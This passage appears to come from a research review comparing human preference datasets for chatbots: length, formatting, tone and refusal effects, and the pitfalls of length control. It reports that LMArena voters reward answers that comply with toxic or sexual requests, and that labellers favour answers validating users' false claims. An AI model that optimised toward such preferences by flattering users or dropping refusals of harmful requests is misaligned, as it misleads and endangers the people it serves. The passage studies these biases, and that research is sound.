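*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on whether experts have similar tastes. Researchers compared answers to questions about scientific literature. The initial 102 voters each had at least two peer-reviewed publications, and the site later accepted votes from other users. The length coefficient from its 20,832 votes is 0.141, a little over half of LMArena's.

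With that many votes, sampling error should be only about 0.03 in either direction, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a sign of less length bias and more reliable votes. Expertise is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Both chatbots also received the same 30 passages from published papers, which may have left less for a longer answer to add.

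Search Arena, a public site for chatbots that search the web, is a closer comparison to SciArena because answers on both platforms include citations. Zhao and colleagues cite a length coefficient of 0.33 for Search Arena. Its voters also favoured answers with more citations (0.209), while citation count had a small effect in SciArena (0.039).

The researchers voting on SciArena cared more than Search Arena's voters about whether citations supported the answer. In SciArena, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradictory ones had a coefficient of −0.154. In Search Arena, the coefficients were 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters apparently rewarded both almost equally. The two groups therefore disagree about irrelevant citations, whereas their preferences for length differ only in strength.

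SciArena can't show whether researchers share the public's taste for formatting, because its designers told the chatbots to write plain text and used another language model to remove any formatting that remained.

### Images and the effect of the task

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) studied 30,000 votes from LMArena conversations in which users uploaded images. The overall length coefficient was 0.27, close to the 0.249 for text. Lists (−0.02) and headers (−0.01) had almost no effect, and bold text had a small one (0.05).

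The effect of length varied widely between tasks. The table covers six of the eight tasks and also shows how often voters chose "both are bad".

| Task | Length coefficient | "Both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 0.46 | 11.3% |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 14.2% |
| Humour | 0.30 | 18.5% |
| Reading text in an image | 0.25 | 20.6% |
| Programming | 0.20 | 29.4% |
| Homework | 0.19 | 31.1% |

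Of these six tasks, length matters more in those where voters reject both answers less often. Chou and colleagues suggest that when both descriptions of an image are reasonable, people may decide by style. On a homework problem, one answer is often wrong, and extra length can't make up for that. The pattern could also arise because a longer description contains more of what the user asked for.

The task of identifying objects, places or people doesn't fit the pattern. It has the lowest length coefficient, 0.17, although voters rejected both answers less often than in programming or homework. Voters most rewarded answers that contained more specific names, with a coefficient of 0.25, compared with 0.13 across all tasks. They also favoured bold text (0.16), which had little effect elsewhere.

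The range within VisionArena, from 0.17 to 0.46, is wider than the gap between LMArena and SciArena, so a different mix of tasks could produce a gap of that size.

### Which figures can be compared

The coefficients from LMArena, VisionArena and RSI Arena all use relative differences, so their sizes are roughly comparable. Compar:IA's are on a different scale, even after converting percentages to log-odds, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the plain difference between the two answers, while LMArena's formula first divides that difference by the answers' combined total.

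Suppose one pair has answers of 1,400 and 700 tokens and another has answers of 100 and 50. LMArena's formula gives both pairs a length difference of 0.33. Compar:IA's regression uses the plain differences, 700 and 50, so the first pair counts 14 times as much.

The choice of formula matters even more for formatting. If one answer has no bold text, LMArena's formula gives a difference of 1 whether the other has one bold phrase or thirty. It therefore often records only which answer uses bold text, while Compar:IA's measure also reflects how much. This may partly explain why bold text looks important in Compar:IA and negligible in LMArena, even if French voters don't like it more than other voters do.

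Even with the same formula, one standard deviation is a smaller difference in length on a site whose chatbots write answers of similar length. The signs of the coefficients are therefore the safest thing to compare across sites. The ranking of the features is also informative when their intervals are narrow and the regressions include similar features. Length ranks first on both LMArena and Compar:IA when the regression includes only length and formatting.

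By that standard, voters across the sites broadly prefer longer answers, and no site shows a reliable overall preference for shorter ones. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, about Scale AI's voting site, also finds strong user preferences for length and formatting. Formatting as a whole helps answers in LMArena, Compar:IA and RSI Arena, though the most important element differs among them. In VisionArena, formatting as a whole hardly matters. The clearest reversal in the effect of formatting occurs within a single site, where code blocks help answers to programming requests but hurt pieces of writing.

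## Which disagreements between datasets remain after length is controlled?

Datasets conflict more clearly when the comparison extends beyond the public voting sites to include crowdworkers, Reddit readers and recruited participants, and when it covers what answers say as well as how they look. The broadest such comparison is *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., released October 2025, published at ICLR 2026), which analysed seven datasets and controlled for length throughout.

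### Finding features without a list

Most studies of preference data start from a list of attributes, so they can't find a preference that nobody thought to include. Movva and colleagues derived the list from the answers, using the sparse autoencoder with which they compared PRISM and Community Alignment. The autoencoder takes d, the difference between the two answers' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent their meaning), and approximates it as a weighted sum of 32 directions:

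d ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

The network learns the directions (v) from the whole dataset, and the weights (z) describe one pair. Training reduces the error of the approximation while keeping only about four of the 32 weights nonzero, so each direction must capture a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as a list in one answer and plain paragraphs in the other. A positive weight means that A has more of the feature, and a negative weight means that B does. Larger networks, with up to 128 directions, had more overlapping features and predicted the labels no better.

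GPT-5 wrote five candidate descriptions of each feature, each after reading a different set of five pairs in which the feature was especially strong. GPT-5 mini then marked which answer better fitted each description in 300 other pairs. The researchers kept the description whose marks correlated best with the feature's weights, and dropped the feature if that correlation could be due to chance. About 20 of the 32 features remained in a typical dataset. The average correlation was only 0.33, so a description such as "refuses the request" is a rough guide to what the feature detects.

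Movva and colleagues use the preference labels only in the last step, where they fit a separate logistic regression for each feature, controlling for the difference in word count. They report each effect as a change in win rate. A change of −30 points means roughly that an answer with the feature wins 35% of the time against an equally long answer without it.

Some annotators in Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing, so the features could be checked against those explanations. Of 5,000 explanations, 60% mentioned at least one of the four or so features active in that pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features drawn at random.

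### What the datasets agree on

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features differ between datasets. Reddit, for instance, has one feature for jokes in place of detailed guidance (+3 points) and another for curt, dismissive quips (−3 points). To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose twelve descriptions general enough to apply to any dataset and fitted the same regression to GPT-5 mini's annotations of 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets.

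Labellers generally preferred direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. Among the dataset-specific features, direct and practical answers gained 36 points in Community Alignment, where lists had a 48-point advantage over paragraphs. Headings, lists and bold text together gained 19 points in LMArena. In HH-RLHF, replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points.

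The LMArena figure looks large compared with the tiny coefficients that LMSYS found for lists, headers and bold text. LMSYS estimated each coefficient while controlling for the other two, whereas the LMArena figure is for a single feature that combines all three. The two studies also used different votes and different controls for length.

The gain for a substantive answer is largest in PRISM, where an informative reply of several sentences has a 44-point advantage over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because Movva and colleagues used only the highest- and lowest-rated answers in each PRISM turn, which differ more than two ordinary answers would.

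### Conflicts over tone

Replacing substantive advice with a flippant joke raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and in LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters also strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations or emoji. In PRISM, dislike of that tone was the largest effect tested. Reddit's readers rewarded a critical stance that stresses harms and negative consequences, but Community Alignment's annotators penalized it.

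Movva and colleagues found that Reddit and LMArena generally disagreed with HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Reddit and LMArena collect votes from people who came to a public website for their own reasons, while the other three recruited their labellers. Recruited labellers may feel they should judge as assessors and reward a serious tone. But five datasets are too few to test this explanation, and they differ in many other ways.

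Differences in topic could also explain why informality has different effects in LMArena and PRISM. PRISM's designers steered many participants towards values and controversies, and people who like a joke in an answer about films may not want one in an answer about abortion. The regression adjusts for word count but not for topic. Comparing the effect of informality on similar prompts from both datasets would help separate these explanations.

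Informal tone is a style attribute, so at least one disagreement over style remains after length is controlled. The disagreement over critical answers is harder to classify because criticism can be a matter of style, but an answer that warns of harms also contains claims that a cheerful one leaves out.

### Conflicts over refusals

The clearest conflict over substance concerns requests that a chatbot might refuse. The table gives the most relevant features from three datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF, which was not in the five-way comparison, contains preferences about the safety of answers.

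| Source | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Typically, one answer declined a toxic request and the other complied, often with unsafe content. Voters almost always chose the one that complied. They also penalized answers that avoided sexual content, and this penalty remained after the researchers controlled for refusals and after they removed every pair with an explicit refusal. LMArena's voters therefore seem to dislike refusals and also to want the sexual content itself.

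The sizes of these effects aren't directly comparable, because they come from separate autoencoders and refusing harmful requests was not among the twelve features that GPT-5 mini marked in every dataset. LMArena's examples are mostly sexual or grotesque fiction, while the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime, so the same person could consistently accept the fiction and reject help with a crime.

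The labels also measure different things. An LMArena visitor typed the request and probably wanted it fulfilled, whereas crowdworkers in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF were only identifying the more harmful reply. The same person could vote for the compliant reply on LMArena and identify it as the more harmful one in the crowdwork task, so the conflict between the labels doesn't prove that the two groups hold different values.

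### Sustainability and irrelevant answers

Community Alignment shows a 34-point penalty for sustainability. General hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain it, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

Movva and colleagues attribute the penalty mainly to irrelevance, as in the answers about a formal outfit and a first website. For another prompt, about what was driving the growth of remote work, the rejected answer cited environmental concerns and the chosen one cited wellbeing and work-life balance. Sustainability is more relevant to this prompt than to the other two, but it is probably a weaker explanation of why people work from home.

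A dataset with many questions about low-carbon travel would probably show the opposite effect, even if its labellers had the same tastes. Controlling for length wouldn't remove this apparent disagreement, because relevance depends on the prompt, not on the response's length.

Annotators' values may still affect how heavily they penalize irrelevance. The penalty varied with their politics and country by more than chance would explain, even though people with different values would all be expected to dislike irrelevance.

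### How much the features explain

To see how much of the predictable signal the features capture, Movva and colleagues predicted the labels from all of a dataset's features together and compared the result with a reward model trained on the full text. Since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, the share recovered is

(AUC of features − 0.5) / (AUC of reward model − 0.5)

| Source | AUC of features | AUC of reward model | Share recovered |
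|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The 93% for LMArena only compares how much the two methods improve on chance, so it doesn't mean that the features explain 93% of votes. It also isn't the share of preferences that come from style, because the 32 features describe any recurring difference in meaning or presentation. LMArena's include refusals and sexual content as well as Markdown.

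HH-RLHF's share is probably low because the autoencoder takes only the answers as input, while whether a crowdworker wants a refusal depends on what the user asked. The researchers also tested a similar predictor that uses the embeddings directly. Adding information about how each answer relates to its prompt raised this predictor's AUC in HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. The reward model's AUC is 0.789, so simple additions of this kind close only part of the gap.

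A list of features also doesn't fully explain how people choose, because it doesn't specify which answer they prefer when different features favour different answers. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) extracted written principles from preference data, then applied them both by giving them to an AI judge and by taking a majority vote among the principles. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time. Labellers for two datasets could likewise favour all the same features but disagree on many pairs because they weigh those features differently.

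### Different tastes within one dataset

Most of Community Alignment's annotators favour lists, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. Movva and colleagues get that figure by assuming that annotators' effects follow a normal curve around the average and estimating the spread. For paragraphs instead of lists, the average effect was −0.37 log-odds per standard deviation of the feature, and the standard deviation across annotators was 0.42. Annotators more than about 0.9 standard deviations above the average therefore prefer paragraphs. No other feature had a spread across annotators above 0.22.

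Direct, practical answers have an average effect of 0.39 and a spread of 0.22, so by the same calculation only about 4% of annotators would prefer the alternative. Emphasis on sustainability has an average effect of −0.28 and the same spread, so about 10% would favour it. Annotators were much closer to unanimous about directness than about layout. The preference for lists also varied with age, gender and education.

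*Diverging Preferences* studies the same question using pairs that several people judged, so the disagreement cannot come from annotators seeing different answers. The pairs come from MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers then read a sample of the disputed pairs and assigned one or more causes to each.

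| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement, even though much longer answers win 73% of the time in MultiPref. Controlling for length doesn't remove this kind of disagreement, because a single length coefficient per dataset describes only the average preference for length.

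The researchers inferred the causes, since the annotators hadn't explained their choices. When three researchers classified the same new examples, they agreed moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The last row also shows how much disagreements depend on the prompts, because annotators can disagree about styles of refusal only if a dataset contains requests that both models refuse.

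*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotator error. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding a settled opinion, especially about values. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

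Both can be right, because some preferences are more stable than others. PRISM's participants differ reliably in how much weight they give to length. But Chen and colleagues found that knowing a participant's history improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone likes improved them by 1.11. Participants had a median of six conversations each, which made individual tastes too hard to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues' result is more relevant to conflicts over harmful requests, where unsettled opinions may explain some of the apparent difference between datasets.

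### Later comparisons

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared MultiPref, LMArena and PRISM on 40 traits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked which answer showed more of each trait, or that the trait didn't apply. Their main measure, strength, combines two quantities:

strength = (2 × win rate − 1) × share of pairs where the trait applies

Each cell in the table gives the win rate of the answer with more of the trait, calculated from the published kappa values, followed by the share of pairs where the trait applies.

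| Trait | MultiPref | LMArena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 68% (96%) | 58% (96%) | 64% (94%) |
| More structured formatting | 75% (47%) | 62% (71%) | 73% (20%) |
| More polite | 71% (34%) | 51% (42%) | 63% (58%) |
| More casual | 60% (7%) | 60% (12%) | 35% (17%) |
| Refuses to answer | 59% (5%) | 13% (7%) | 34% (16%) |
| More offensive | 15% (1%) | 87% (1%) | 29% (2%) |

All three sources reward verbosity and structure. Formatting's strength is about half as large in PRISM as in LMArena (0.09 against 0.17), but PRISM's participants rarely saw two answers that differed in structure. When they did, they chose the more structured one more often than LMArena's participants did.

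The conflicts resemble those that Movva and colleagues found. Casual language helps in LMArena and hurts in PRISM. Refusals do badly in LMArena but win slightly more than half the time in MultiPref, probably because MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where refusal is more often the right response. Offensive answers show the widest gap, although the trait applied to only 70 of the 10,000 LMArena pairs.

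LMArena and PRISM conflict over casual language both in Movva and colleagues' results, which control for length, and in Findeis and colleagues' results, which do not. This is only a partial replication because both teams used PRISM and some of the same LMArena votes, though they used different AI judges and different descriptions of the trait.

The choice of judge matters more for tone than for refusals. Findeis and colleagues repeated a comparison of chatbots, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead of Gemini. One chatbot's score for casual language rose from 0.03 to 0.63, while no score for refusals moved by more than about 0.01. The evidence for the conflict over tone is therefore less secure, even though it appeared in the preference data with two judges.

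Evidence for a shared preference can also rest on unreliable labels. The more factually correct answer seemed to do better in all three sources, but Gemini agreed with human readers about which answer was more correct only 64% of the time, compared with 95% for verbosity.

On identical pairs, MultiPref's two sets of expert labels, two sets of non-expert labels and one set from GPT-4 Turbo differed in strength by at most 0.08 on any trait. The largest difference between datasets was 0.20, so changing the whole dataset mattered more than changing the type of labeller. This fits the view that prompts and answers account for much of the difference between sources, though LMArena's visitors may also differ more from MultiPref's labellers than those labellers differ from one another.

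In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether people reward answers that validate what the user says, a preference that matters for honesty. Gemini 3 Flash scored each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out pairs with equal scores.

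| Source | Preferred answer is more validating | Equal | Less validating | More validating, when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

HH-RLHF and LMArena conflict over jokes and refusals, but they are indistinguishable here once ties are excluded. The datasets evidently don't form fixed groups, and knowing that two of them conflict over one feature does little to predict whether they will conflict over another.

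The datasets diverge more when the user is wrong. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more validating answer was preferred more often than it was rejected, by 23.4 percentage points in LMArena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it was rejected more often, by 2.3 points. That margin is too small to be good evidence of a reversal, but the gap between LMArena and the other two datasets is large. None of these margins are adjusted for length, so differences in length may contribute to them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people vote for what they personally like on an open website and judge more carefully when a project asks about values.

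### Style other than length

Movva and colleagues controlled only for word count. Their results make length an unlikely cause of the remaining conflicts, if its effect is roughly linear, but they don't rule out other stylistic differences. In LMArena, for example, a refusal is usually a few plain sentences, while the answer that complies may have headings and lists. Some of the 31-point penalty could therefore reflect a preference for formatting.

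Formatting probably doesn't explain the whole conflict between datasets over harmful requests. Replies in HH-RLHF are too short to contain many headings or lists, so a preference for formatting can't easily explain why its annotators favor replies that don't engage with violent or illegal requests.

Another check makes it less likely that the features merely duplicate one another. For each of five datasets, the researchers put the ten strongest features into one regression, and 47 of the 50 features still predicted the labels. But a feature can stay significant while its effect shrinks a great deal, and each regression covered only one dataset, so the check doesn't show how much of a difference between two datasets would remain.

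Because Movva and colleagues report only length-controlled effects, we also can't tell from their results how much length contributed to each conflict. Without the control, a conflict over jokes might have been wider, narrower, or hidden. Fitting the twelve shared features without controls, then with word count, and then with word count plus formatting and tone would distinguish these possibilities. Tone would have to be left out of the controls when the feature under study is informality, because controlling for tone would remove the effect being measured.

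## When does controlling for length give the wrong answer?

Style control works well when extra length adds no useful content. If a response is longer because it contains more of what the reader needs, the adjustment also removes some of the effect of its quality. Statisticians call this over-adjustment, and it can make a disagreement about substance look like one about length.

### When extra length is extra content

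Imagine two sources, P and Q, whose labellers ignore length and count the useful points in each answer. P's labellers choose the answer with more points 70% of the time. Q's labellers want only the essentials and choose the one with fewer points 70% of the time. Every point takes 50 words, so the answer with more points is always longer. An AI judge marks which answer is more thorough and is right in 80% of pairs.

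The answer marked as thorough wins 62% of the time in P (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%) and 38% in Q. Two equally long answers contain the same number of points, so each wins half the time in both sources. The earlier caveat example had the same figures, but its labellers cared only about length, so it was correct to conclude that the sources disagreed about length. That conclusion is wrong for P and Q, which disagree about how much an answer should cover.

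Collecting more labels of the same kind would not separate the two cases. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that length can be a mediator, a step through which other qualities affect the label, and that preference data alone can't fully identify which features are spurious. Separating the cases requires changing length independently of content, for example by adding words without adding points.

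*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides an answer's quality into desirability, such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. When GPT-4 judged altered versions of its own answers against the originals, extra words helped when they added information. More detailed answers beat the originals, and concise ones lost. An answer pasted three times in a row was longer but no more informative, and it lost more often than it won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost.

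The same study tests a well-known form of length control from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). This method fits a regression to GPT-4's verdicts with terms for the chatbot, the length difference and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length difference to zero and calculates the win rate. The alternative is to replace the reference answer with one of similar length and repeat the comparison. The table shows win rates for GPT-4 under three instructions.

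| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, original reference | Regression, equal length | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The regression is meant to estimate what would happen at equal length, so comparing it with the last column is fairer than comparing it with the first. The gaps from the last column are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* uses the first column and treats the 24-point gap for concise answers as a failure, which is too harsh.

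The largest of these gaps looks like over-adjustment. People preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 59% of the time even when the reference was about as long, yet these answers scored no better than GPT-4's ordinary answers in the regression. The gap probably isn't due to people and the AI judge having different preferences, since GPT-4 gave these answers a 57.8% win rate against the references of similar length. But the new references may differ from the old ones in more than length.

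Some methods go further and aim for no relationship between length and score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) train a reward model this way in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, but they doubt that zero is the right target because people often prefer thorough explanations and sometimes ask for long answers. In their test pairs from Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the longer one 58% of the time, and aiming for zero treats that whole preference for length as an error.

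### When short, complete answers are missing

To separate the effects of completeness and length, a dataset needs some short complete answers and some long incomplete ones. This requirement is called overlap, or positivity. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the same two features as an example of how overlap can fail, since complete answers usually need elaboration and are rarely succinct.

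A regression will still produce an estimate without overlap. Suppose the complete answer is always 100 to 300 words longer than the incomplete one and wins 70% of the time, whatever the gap. A straight line fitted to these results is flat, so the regression estimates that length has no effect and that a complete answer would also win 70% of the time at equal length. But the labellers might care only about length, with the benefit levelling off at 100 words, in which case the win rate at equal length would be 50%. The dataset fits both explanations equally well because it has no pairs with a gap below 100 words.

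Partial overlap causes a milder version of the same problem. If completeness and length have a correlation of 0.9, estimating the effect of completeness takes about five times as many pairs as it would if they were uncorrelated.

The problem can go unnoticed when a reward model predicts well within a source. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets from UltraFeedback in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees. They generated the labels with a known formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then tested reward models on new pairs with the same correlation, and on pairs where the more truthful response tended to be worse at following instructions.

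| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar pairs barely changed, even as the models became worse at telling the two qualities apart. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so this case isn't unusual. Length and completeness should behave the same way, though the experiment did not test them.

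The same gap can affect evaluations of chatbots. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a chatbot whose answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters after training. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score looked too high compared with its results on another benchmark, possibly because it wrote too few short answers for the regression to estimate how good they would be. The paper suggests prompting such a chatbot for shorter and longer answers. For an existing preference dataset, a first step is to count the pairs in which the answer with the feature is shorter. If there are almost none, the dataset has too little evidence to answer the question.

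Confounding is a separate problem, in which something outside the answers affects both what labellers see and what they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialized questions, receive answers full of jargon and also like jargon more than other people do. A source with many experts would make jargon look good for specialized questions, even though a layperson asking the same questions might hate it. Controlling for length doesn't help, because the data lacks laypeople's judgements of answers to experts' questions.

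HH-RLHF has this structure, because the crowdworkers' goals also shaped their requests. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used extra labels, generated for the missing combinations, to test whether reward models could predict, for instance, which reply to a provocative request is more helpful. Accuracy on such cases was below 55% when each type of request appeared with only one goal in the training data, and it rose as the training data included more of the other combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave the case of several datasets to future work, but note that data from different environments can sometimes make up for missing overlap.

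### What a word count leaves free

Controlling for word count does not remove other differences in style, as the comparison by Movva and colleagues showed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text separately from length. *CoLD* (2025), which studies models that score each step of a mathematical solution, finds that token counts also do not capture redundant phrasing and wordy transitions.

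Controlling one attribute can strengthen another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length while training a small chatbot, its answers became shorter but more confident, and it got fewer open-ended trivia questions right.

Adding more attributes to the regression makes over-adjustment and missing overlap more likely. Headings may help readers find what they need, so controlling for them can remove a real difference in quality. Few pairs differ in headings while matching in length, bold text and lists, so there is little data for estimating the effect of headings alone. Compar:IA's coefficients shrank as the regression gained more features, which shows how hard it is to separate the attributes' effects.

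A straight-line term for length can also invent a disagreement. Suppose everyone's ideal answer is 200 words long, and an answer's score falls with the square of its distance from that ideal:

score = −0.85 × ((words − 200) / 100)²

One source compares 100-word answers with 200-word answers, and another compares 200-word answers with 300-word answers. The labellers in both sources have the same taste in length, but their tastes look opposite because the longer answer wins 70% of the time in the first source and 30% in the second. Controlling for the length difference doesn't remove this apparent disagreement, because the difference is 100 words in every pair.

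The remedy is to use the length of each answer, L, and let its effect curve:

log-odds that A wins = α + βf + γ₁(L of A − L of B) + γ₂(L of A² − L of B²)

As before, f records which answer has the feature under study, and β is the feature's effect. Fitting this regression to both sources together gives a single curve that peaks at 200 words. Each source alone contains only two lengths, too few to distinguish the curve from a straight line.

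Curves like this are plausible. Zhao and colleagues plotted a reward model's scores against length and found that scores rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then stayed flat or fell slightly. The ideal length also depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a good summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so a regression may need a different curve for each type of prompt. Chen and colleagues found that people in PRISM gave more weight to length when they had written a longer prompt or were discussing a controversial topic.

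### When the judge's taste enters the measurements

Word counts are exact, but researchers often rely on an AI judge to mark features such as accuracy or thoroughness. Suppose the two answers in every pair are equally accurate, but one has a list. A judge that must pick the more accurate answer picks the one with the list 70% of the time because the list looks authoritative. If labellers in one source also choose the list 70% of the time, the answer marked as more accurate wins 58% of the time (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%). In a source whose labellers choose the list only 30% of the time, it wins 42% of the time. The sources appear to disagree about accuracy when they actually disagree about lists, and controlling for length does not correct this.

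Random errors instead pull the measured win rate toward 50%. In Findeis and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people about factual correctness 64% of the time. A judge that is right that often would turn a true win rate of 70% into about 56%. Random errors also make over-adjustment more likely. If the judge measures thoroughness badly while the word count is exact, the regression attributes some of the effect of thoroughness to word count. In sources P and Q, the answer judged "thorough" was shorter only when the judge had made a mistake.

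Replacing an AI judge with simple text measures avoids the judge's biases, but those measures can fail to capture the intended quality at all. Chen and colleagues used the number of numerals and capitalized words per 100 words as a rough measure of how factual and informative an answer is. It had almost no relationship with how factual PRISM's participants thought the answer was (a standardized coefficient of 0.01). Length had a stronger relationship, at 0.09. Longer answers may have contained more facts or only seemed to, so length could bias people's ratings as it can an AI judge's.

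The best protection is to publish the error rate of each measurement. Chen and colleagues used fixed rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers in PRISM's written feedback, and had an independent person code 222 comments without seeing the results. About three quarters of the requests the rules flagged were real, but the rules found only about a fifth of all requests, so readers know the counts are too low. When an AI judge marks the features, researchers can also repeat the marking with a second judge and with the formatting removed. If removing bold text changes which answer the judge marks as more accurate, the judge wasn't measuring accuracy alone.

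### Bias to remove or a preference to respect?

Even with perfect measurements, people would still disagree about whether a preference for style should count. Dubois and colleagues want their benchmark to put content before style. They call length an "undesirable mediator", and their best argument is that developers can easily exploit it. Without length control, the same GPT-4 model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. With length control, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark without length control is a poor guide to which model is better, because one sentence of instructions can change a model's score so much.

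Length control also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The Arena ranking at the time used people's votes without style control, so the improvement suggests that GPT-4's judgments favored length more than people's votes did. It doesn't show that people are wrong to prefer longer responses. In Compar:IA's check against external benchmarks, adjusting people's votes for style did not improve agreement.

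*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* includes a case that most people would call bias. A user asked whether a tweet was offensive, a question too simple to need a long answer. GPT-4 preferred an answer with hundreds of words of general reflection, while people preferred a much shorter one.

But people do ask for particular styles and mean it. Chen and colleagues detected at least one request for a longer or more detailed answer from 24% of PRISM's participants, and for a shorter one from 7%. Participants' ratings tended to match these requests. Brevity is part of what makes an answer useful to someone reading on a phone between meetings, and a regression that treats it as noise discards a sincere request.

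*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower standard, at least for school mathematics. Length may affect an answer's score, but verbosity alone shouldn't make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. The paper compares wrong answers with concise correct ones, averaging 171 words, and with verbose correct ones, averaging 477. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when that answer was verbose. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for verbosity, had the opposite fault and chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was verbose. This standard is attractive because nobody has to decide how long a good answer should be, but it only works for questions with a right answer.

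Whether to control for length when comparing datasets depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer who wants to know whether two groups would be happy with the same chatbot should not control for length or layout, because the groups' tastes in both affect whether they like it. A researcher who wants to know whether the groups disagree about refusals should hold style constant. The developer and the researcher can correctly reach different conclusions about the same two datasets.

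### Checks that make a verdict credible

The easiest safeguard is to publish raw and adjusted results side by side. A reader who saw only the adjusted 50% in each source would think P and Q did not differ. Seeing the raw 62% and 38% as well shows that they do, and that the difference is closely tied to length. The reader can then investigate whether the difference comes from wordiness or content.

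The next check is to repeat the analysis with different controls, such as none, word count, a curved effect of length, and length with formatting. A conflict that appears in every version is more convincing than one that depends on the choice of controls. Researchers should choose the versions before seeing the results. Chen and colleagues wrote down a plan before testing whether people reward the qualities they say they value. Their main test of seven qualities together gave a p-value of 0.15, but replacing two of the measures gave 0.02, with an average effect near zero both times. Reporting only the second result would have been misleading.

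Controlled pairs can break the link between length and content, but the edits need checking for unintended changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to begin with a vowel or a consonant, and compared a reward model's scores. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, so when originals were compared with rewrites, opening vowels seemed to lower the scores. Comparing two rewrites of each review, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with chatbot answers, almost removed this false effect. On several real reward models, this method gave much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers.

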